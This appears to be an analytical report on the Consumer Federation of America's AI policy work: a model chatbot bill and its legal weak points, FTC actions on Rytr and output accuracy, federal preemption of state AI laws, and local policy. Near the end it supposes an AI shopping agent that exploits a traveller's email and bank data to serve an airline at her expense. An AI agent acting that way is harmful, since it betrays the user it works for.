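Suppose a provider trains its model on an adult user's chats without consent, uses the same chats to choose an advertisement, and omits the hourly notice. Training and advertising would be two violations of Section 2, at $5,000 each. The missed notices would add $5,000 in total under Section 3, however many there were. The user could recover $15,000 in statutory damages, plus legal fees and possibly punitive damages. If the user's actual losses under either section were higher, the court could award those instead.

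This calculation counts each forbidden practice as one violation. The bill does not specify how to count violations, and a court might count each advertisement separately. Twenty advertisements chosen using the user's chats would then cost the provider $100,000 on their own.

The private right of action covers only Sections 2 and 3, so a family could not use it to enforce Section 4 if a provider left on a feature that made their child dependent on its chatbot. They would have to rely on the state's attorney general, a district attorney or a municipality, or bring a product liability claim if the child had been injured.

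### Objections and replies

Companies would probably challenge the law on free speech grounds, and Winters and colleagues say they drafted it to withstand constitutional challenges. The outcome would depend largely on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, according to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*. She also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so the court never decided the speech question on a full record. CFA overstated the ruling in its 2025 complaint, where it said the court had affirmed that First Amendment rights do not attach to chatbot output.

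The rule on parental consent looks particularly vulnerable. A provider could not process a child's chats without a parent's permission, and each state would choose whether this applied to users under 13 or under 18. Since a chatbot must process a message to answer it, the rule would in effect require permission to use a chatbot at all. In February 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked a Virginia law that restricted minors' use of social media. Syracuse Law Review's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors* explains that the trade association NetChoice had relied on a Supreme Court decision against requiring parents' consent before children can hear or say things. Supporters of the bill can answer that a chatbot's replies are not other people's posts, but the *Garcia* case left that distinction unsettled. Choosing 13 would be safer, because federal privacy law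 already requires parental consent for collecting data online from children under 13.

Parts of Section 3 could also forbid true statements. A company whose chatbot matched doctors in a trial might break the law by advertising the result, and a company whose system keeps chats confidential could not say so. Limiting both bans to false or misleading claims would solve this and still cover Emilie.

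Strict liability is another concern. Winters and colleagues compare chatbots to faulty airbags and to chargers that start fires, but people suing over those products normally have to prove a defect. Section 7 mentions only an injury that the provider caused, not a defect. Providers might respond by making their chatbots refuse to discuss mental health at all, which would also affect people who find these conversations helpful. In the bill's defence, users cannot inspect or test a model before relying on it, while a company can do both and buy insurance. Plaintiffs would also still have to prove causation, which is often difficult after a suicide. According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by late October 2026. Requiring plaintiffs to prove a defect would bring the bill closer to the law on airbags and chargers.

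Class actions could make even small violations very expensive. If 100,000 people each had the $15,000 claim in the example, the total would be $1.5 billion, whether or not any of them had lost money. A company facing that sum might settle even a weak case. Without fixed amounts, though, few people could afford to sue over a privacy violation that caused no measurable loss. The cap on Section 3 damages limits the exposure somewhat, but Section 2 has no such cap. The bill also doesn't address arbitration clauses, which companies could use to keep many customers out of class actions.

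The bill declares that any violation of Section 2 or 3 is an "injury in fact", the kind of harm a plaintiff needs to sue in federal court, but a legislature cannot settle that by declaring it. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court required a concrete harm, usually one resembling an injury that courts have traditionally recognised. Using intimate conversations for advertising resembles an invasion of privacy, so that claim has a reasonable chance. A missed hourly notice alone probably would not be enough. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, and some are less strict, so the clause could still help plaintiffs there.

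### Progress of the bill

By July 2026, lawmakers had introduced the model bill in nine states, and a federal version, H.R. 9619, was before the House of Representatives. No state appears to have enacted the model bill since then, and there is no sign of a vote on H.R. 9619. The federal bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Some states have taken a narrower approach. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The People-First bill would not ban therapy chatbots that claimed neither a professional licence nor confidentiality, but it would regulate many other products as well.

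That breadth is likely to attract more opponents. Even HB 952, a Maryland bill limited to companion chatbots, drew requests for amendments from the state's bankers and opposition from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, according to testimony published by the Maryland General Assembly (2026). Banks that use chatbots for customer service would have more reason to object to the People-First bill because it would apply to them directly.

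## Federal enforcement, state power and the wider agenda

CFA can send evidence to regulators but cannot make them act on it. Its model bills are useful only if states remain free to pass them. Winters argues that the Trump administration has undermined both efforts by dropping cases against companies and trying to restrict state AI laws.

### Sexual images made with Grok

CFA first asked authorities to investigate Grok's image generator in 2025. By January 2026, it had renewed the call, urging the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Justice Department and state attorneys general to act against xAI, Grok's developer, over non-consensual sexual images.

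These agencies have different powers. The FTC could bring an unfairness claim. That claim looks strong because the people in the pictures may never have used Grok and cannot reasonably prevent the injury. The FTC also enforces the requirement in the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 that platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Justice Department can prosecute people who publish such images. The FCC's role is less obvious because it mainly regulates broadcasters and telecommunications companies.

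X, the social network that carries Grok, announced in January 2026 that it had stopped the tool from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. But in July, xAI sued Minnesota over the first state law to ban "nudification" technology. Consumer Federation of America (2026) cited the lawsuit in a comment to the FTC.

California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI in January. None of the three federal agencies appears to have announced a case against the company. This does not prove that they ignored CFA, because agencies often keep investigations confidential.

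### The Rytr order

Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, was one of five companies the FTC pursued in September 2024 in a sweep called Operation AI Comply, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The FTC alleged that the tool let subscribers generate false reviews, including details they had not supplied. Rytr settled, and the resulting order banned it from offering any AI service that generates customer reviews or testimonials.

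In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review past orders and try to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency set aside the Rytr order on December 22, its first action under that instruction, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

The FTC said in its announcement that the facts alleged in 2024 did not amount to a violation of Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened a young industry. The law firm Alston & Bird reported that Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Rytr agreed to the change.

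CFA called the decision a "corporate pardon". The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives some support to the charge that politics played a part, since it begins with the race for global dominance in AI and the president's policies. However, the legal disagreement predates the Action Plan. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the Rytr case in 2024, when the commission approved it three to two.

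The original order was also very broad. It covered reviews that AI wrote from a real customer's notes as well as fabricated ones. The FTC could have narrowed the order to stop Rytr from inventing details. By cancelling it completely, the agency made it harder to use the means and instrumentalities theory against other AI suppliers, which hurts CFA's complaint about Speechify.

CFA now wants Congress to state in law that companies can be held responsible for facilitating illegal behaviour. Such a law would need a knowledge requirement to avoid covering the makers of ordinary software.

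Winters gave the Senate Committee on Aging other examples of what he considers pardons. He said the FTC dropped an investigation into a data breach at MGM's casinos soon after Ferguson became chairman. The timing doesn't show why it did so. He also said the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer finance, had dismissed cases worth an estimated $3.5 billion to consumers. That figure comes from a report by Senator Elizabeth Warren, who helped create the bureau and is a prominent critic of the administration.

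### The FTC's statement on accuracy

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on a national policy for AI. It directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when developers alter a model's output because of state law, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The FTC published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026.

According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the FTC argues that because AI companies have advertised their products as giving the best answer they can, a company that steers a model away from a correct answer without telling users may be deceiving them. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported that the warning covers companies that alter outputs to comply with legislation in Colorado and other states.

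Suppose a developer adjusts a hiring tool, as state law requires, so that its rankings do not disadvantage an ethnic group. In the FTC's view, the tool could mislead an employer who expected the most accurate ranking. According to Reed Smith (2026), the developer could avoid this problem by disclosing repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that the system prioritizes other objectives over accuracy.

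CFA asked the FTC to withdraw the whole statement. It objected most strongly to the claim that Section 5 may preempt state AI laws. The FTC acknowledges in the statement that the FTC Act has no provision expressly preempting such laws, but argues that preemption is implied. CFA replied that only Congress can decide when an agency may override state law, and warned that courts could come to rely on the statement even though it is not binding.

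Courts sometimes find that a federal law preempts state law by implication, even without an express provision. They usually ask whether a company can obey both laws and whether the state law obstructs what Congress intended. The FTC's advice weakens its case on the first point, since a developer that discloses the adjustment could apparently satisfy both Colorado and the FTC.

CFA's fear about the courts may be exaggerated. The law firm BCLP (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But the threat of an investigation could still discourage companies from complying fully with state law.

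CFA also accused the FTC of policing AI outputs to suit a political agenda. In its complaints about therapist chatbots, CFA itself asks the FTC to treat false outputs as deceptive. Those complaints differ because anyone can check whether a chatbot holds a North Carolina licence, while the "correct" ranking of job applicants depends partly on what the employer ought to value. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also called on the FTC to withdraw its AI policy proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argued that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

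The FTC's only two sitting commissioners voted 2-0 for the proposal (FTC, 2026). The FTC Act provides for five commissioners, with no more than three from one party. CFA wants Congress and the administration to restore that structure after Trump removed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC closed its consultation on July 31, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, and does not appear to have adopted a final statement since.

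### Attempts to limit state AI laws

The accuracy statement belongs to a longer effort to prevent states from regulating AI.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in the House budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, which would steer federal money away from states with "onerous" AI rules | White House policy |
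| November 2025 | Republican attempt to revive preemption in Congress | Left out of the annual defence bill |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which also told the Justice Department to challenge state laws | Cannot itself cancel a state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework for national legislation | Needs Congress to act |
| June 2026 | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Introduced in July, not enacted |

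CFA opposed these efforts from the start. *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* described the funding condition as an attempt to revive a "soundly defeated" moratorium. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but had no more success.

The 2026 bill offered more in return for preempting state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft on June 4. It would block state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours.

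How much state consumer law the bill would block is less clear than some of its critics suggest. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) opposes the bill, but describes it as prohibiting state and local laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported that the bill would not directly cover most businesses that merely use AI.

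On that description, a state could probably still bring an ordinary deception case over a chatbot that claims a false licence. The People-First Chatbot Bill would be only partly safe. Its hourly notice concerns how a company offers a chatbot, but a developer could argue that the federal law blocks the bill's limits on training with users' conversations, because they regulate how a chatbot is developed.

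In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026), Winters said the bill would create a "weak and convoluted regulatory state" while often preventing states from protecting their residents. He urged Congress to drop the bill rather than amend it, and to pass bills on privacy, scams, chatbot liability, surveillance pricing and data centres. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group with a different objection, that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

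CFA and over 130 other organisations then wrote to Congress against the bill. They said they did not oppose a national approach, and asked for "a strong federal floor" that states could build on (Consumer Federation of America, *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress*, 2026). The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption have three main arguments, all of which appear in Executive Order 14365. The first is the cost of complying with different state laws. A company that sells one model across the country has to study each state's definitions, notices and reporting duties, which is easier for Google than for a start-up. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has cited an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that 50 different state privacy laws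 could cost $1 trillion more than a single federal law. The estimate dates from 2022, is based on every state passing its own law, and covers privacy laws, so it is weak evidence of what AI laws would cost.

The second argument is that state rules can conflict or affect people outside the state that wrote them. Developers rarely train a separate model for each state, so a strict rule in one large state may determine what people everywhere receive, even in states whose voters rejected such a rule. The order also claims that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination may force models to produce false results.

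The third is competitiveness. The administration sees AI as a race with foreign adversaries and argues that companies will fall behind if they have to comply with 50 different sets of state laws while developing their systems. It wants Congress to adopt one framework that imposes as little burden as possible.

Winters told the Senate committee that complaints about a "patchwork" of state laws do not justify stopping state legislatures. He said Congress should set a strong national floor if state laws conflict, but that blocking the states before meaningful federal protections exist would leave older people exposed as scams evolve. In response to concerns about competitiveness, the June letter says that protecting people from a new technology's harms earns the public trust the technology needs to succeed.

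The reply is strong on timing, because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law and a moratorium alone would cancel state protections without replacing them. It is weaker on cost, because state rules could still differ under a federal floor.

CFA may also be more flexible on preemption than its slogans suggest. In the same testimony, Winters praised the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill that would have given people new privacy rights but also displaced many state privacy laws. The June letter leaves room for a similar trade, since it objects to losing state laws until Congress offers "far stronger protections". CFA's practical disagreement with Obernolte and Trahan seems to be partly about how much protection Congress should offer in return for displacing state laws.

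### Laws on automated decisions

In January 2025, CFA gave oral testimony to state lawmakers on a Texas AI bill, a Connecticut AI bill and a framework for AI laws that other states could copy. According to *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* (Consumer Federation of America, 2025), CFA warned against overbroad exemptions and affirmative defences, and called for transparency, enforcement resources and a private right of action.

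If the law exempts any system that only advises a human, a landlord who uses software to score rental applicants could avoid the law by having an employee approve every score without reading the file. A narrower exemption would apply only if the employee really reconsidered the application.

An affirmative defence lets a company avoid liability by proving certain facts. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, protected a company that found and corrected a violation through its own testing and followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk. This gives companies a reason to look for problems. But if the defence is too broad, a company whose software wrongly rejected hundreds of people could avoid liability by producing the right paperwork.

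Without transparency, a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. Many attorneys general lack the technical staff needed to examine a scoring system, so enforcement money and a private right of action both matter.

Businesses resist this last demand most. The Chamber has cited a paper by its own Institute for Legal Reform that calls private lawsuits "ill-suited" to privacy claims. But a law that only an understaffed office can enforce may have little effect. Texas passed a narrower law later in 2025 that only its attorney general can enforce. The Connecticut bill failed that year.

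### Kitchen Table AI Policy

CFA set out its broader position in a September 2026 blog post, *Kitchen Table AI Policy*. The post groups its proposals under privacy, personal autonomy, fairness, safety, affordability and "sanity", and calls for a focus on "the very real damage AI companies are doing today". It puts present harms first but does not judge how likely or serious future dangers are. Winters had gone further in 2023, while at EPIC, when he called existential risk speculative.

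The post's emphasis matches that of the bills CFA wanted instead of the Great American AI Act. None of those bills was mainly about catastrophic misuse or loss of control over advanced systems.

### AI agents and surveillance pricing

In July, Winters told senators that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, had "not come to fruition entirely yet". That was already out of date for software development, where agents were doing large amounts of work, and was becoming so for shopping. Walmart and Google were introducing assistants that help people shop and buy, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Lindsay Owens Asks “How Do We Stop AI Agents* (2026). *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, from the Open Markets Institute, which like Groundwork is critical of large corporations, adds that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are also building agents into their existing products.

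Winters returned to the subject on October 13. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* describes agents as "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the practice of using personal data to set different prices for different people. Under dynamic pricing, by contrast, prices change with demand or time but can be the same for everyone buying at a given moment.

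A traveller's AI agent could read her email, which shows that she must be at a wedding on Saturday, and her bank balance, which shows that she can afford more than the $300 an airline normally charges for the flight. If the agent's operator shares this information or earns a commission from the airline, she might see a price of $360 and have no way of knowing that it was set for her. An agent working only for her could use the same information to find a cheaper flight. Winters therefore wants a legal standard that requires agents to act in the user's interest and protect sensitive data.

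It is not clear how common the practice is. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* links Walmart's agent, Sparky, to 35% higher spending by shoppers, but people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use it. Higher spending also doesn't prove that anyone paid a personalised price. CFA has asked Congress to publish a report on the scale of algorithmic pricing.

States have moved faster than Congress. In a briefing written with EPIC, Consumer Federation of America (2026) counted over 40 state bills on surveillance and dynamic pricing in 2026, and new laws in Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. It warned that some laws confuse the two practices. A law that mistakenly restricted dynamic pricing instead of surveillance pricing might ban a late-evening discount on bread but allow a shop to charge someone more because of their browsing history.

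### Plans for Congress and local government

The Consumer Federation of America published its *Blueprint for a Consumer-First 120th Congress* (2026) in June and reissued it on November 10, after the midterm elections. The June edition covers issues ranging from food to housing. Its chapter on AI and privacy has six parts: personal data, scams, pricing, chatbots, data centres, and technology companies' ties to the White House.

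Many of the proposed changes to the law restate CFA's positions on data minimisation, generative AI and chatbots that claim professional licences. CFA also wants to end Section 230 protection for paid advertisements, and asks Congress to consider a moratorium on new data centres. A moratorium would go much further than making data centres pay for the extra electricity they need, and could raise the cost of computing for useful services as well as harmful ones.

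Much of the rest is oversight, which does not need the president's signature. CFA asks for hearings on industry influence over the president's AI order, on the Rytr decision, and on what it calls "inappropriate meddling" by White House adviser David Sacks in child safety bills in Utah, Florida and Louisiana. Democrats won both houses in November and will choose the committee chairs from January, so these hearings are more likely than any of the new laws.

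On November 18, CFA released its Local Government AI Policy Toolkit for towns, cities and counties. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Consumer group releases toolkit urging local governments to rein in AI harms* (2026) reported that the toolkit covers transparency, governments' own use of AI, and simple ways for residents to report harm. Each recommendation comes with examples of existing policies that other places can copy.

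A city has the most control over what it buys. It can publish a list of its automated systems, which would have saved EPIC much of its 14-month search in Washington, D.C. It can also refuse contracts with suppliers that don't allow independent testing. It has less power over a chatbot company in another state, and state law may limit what it can regulate. The draft Great American AI Act would have restricted state and local laws on AI development, but a city's conditions for its own purchases would be more likely to remain valid.
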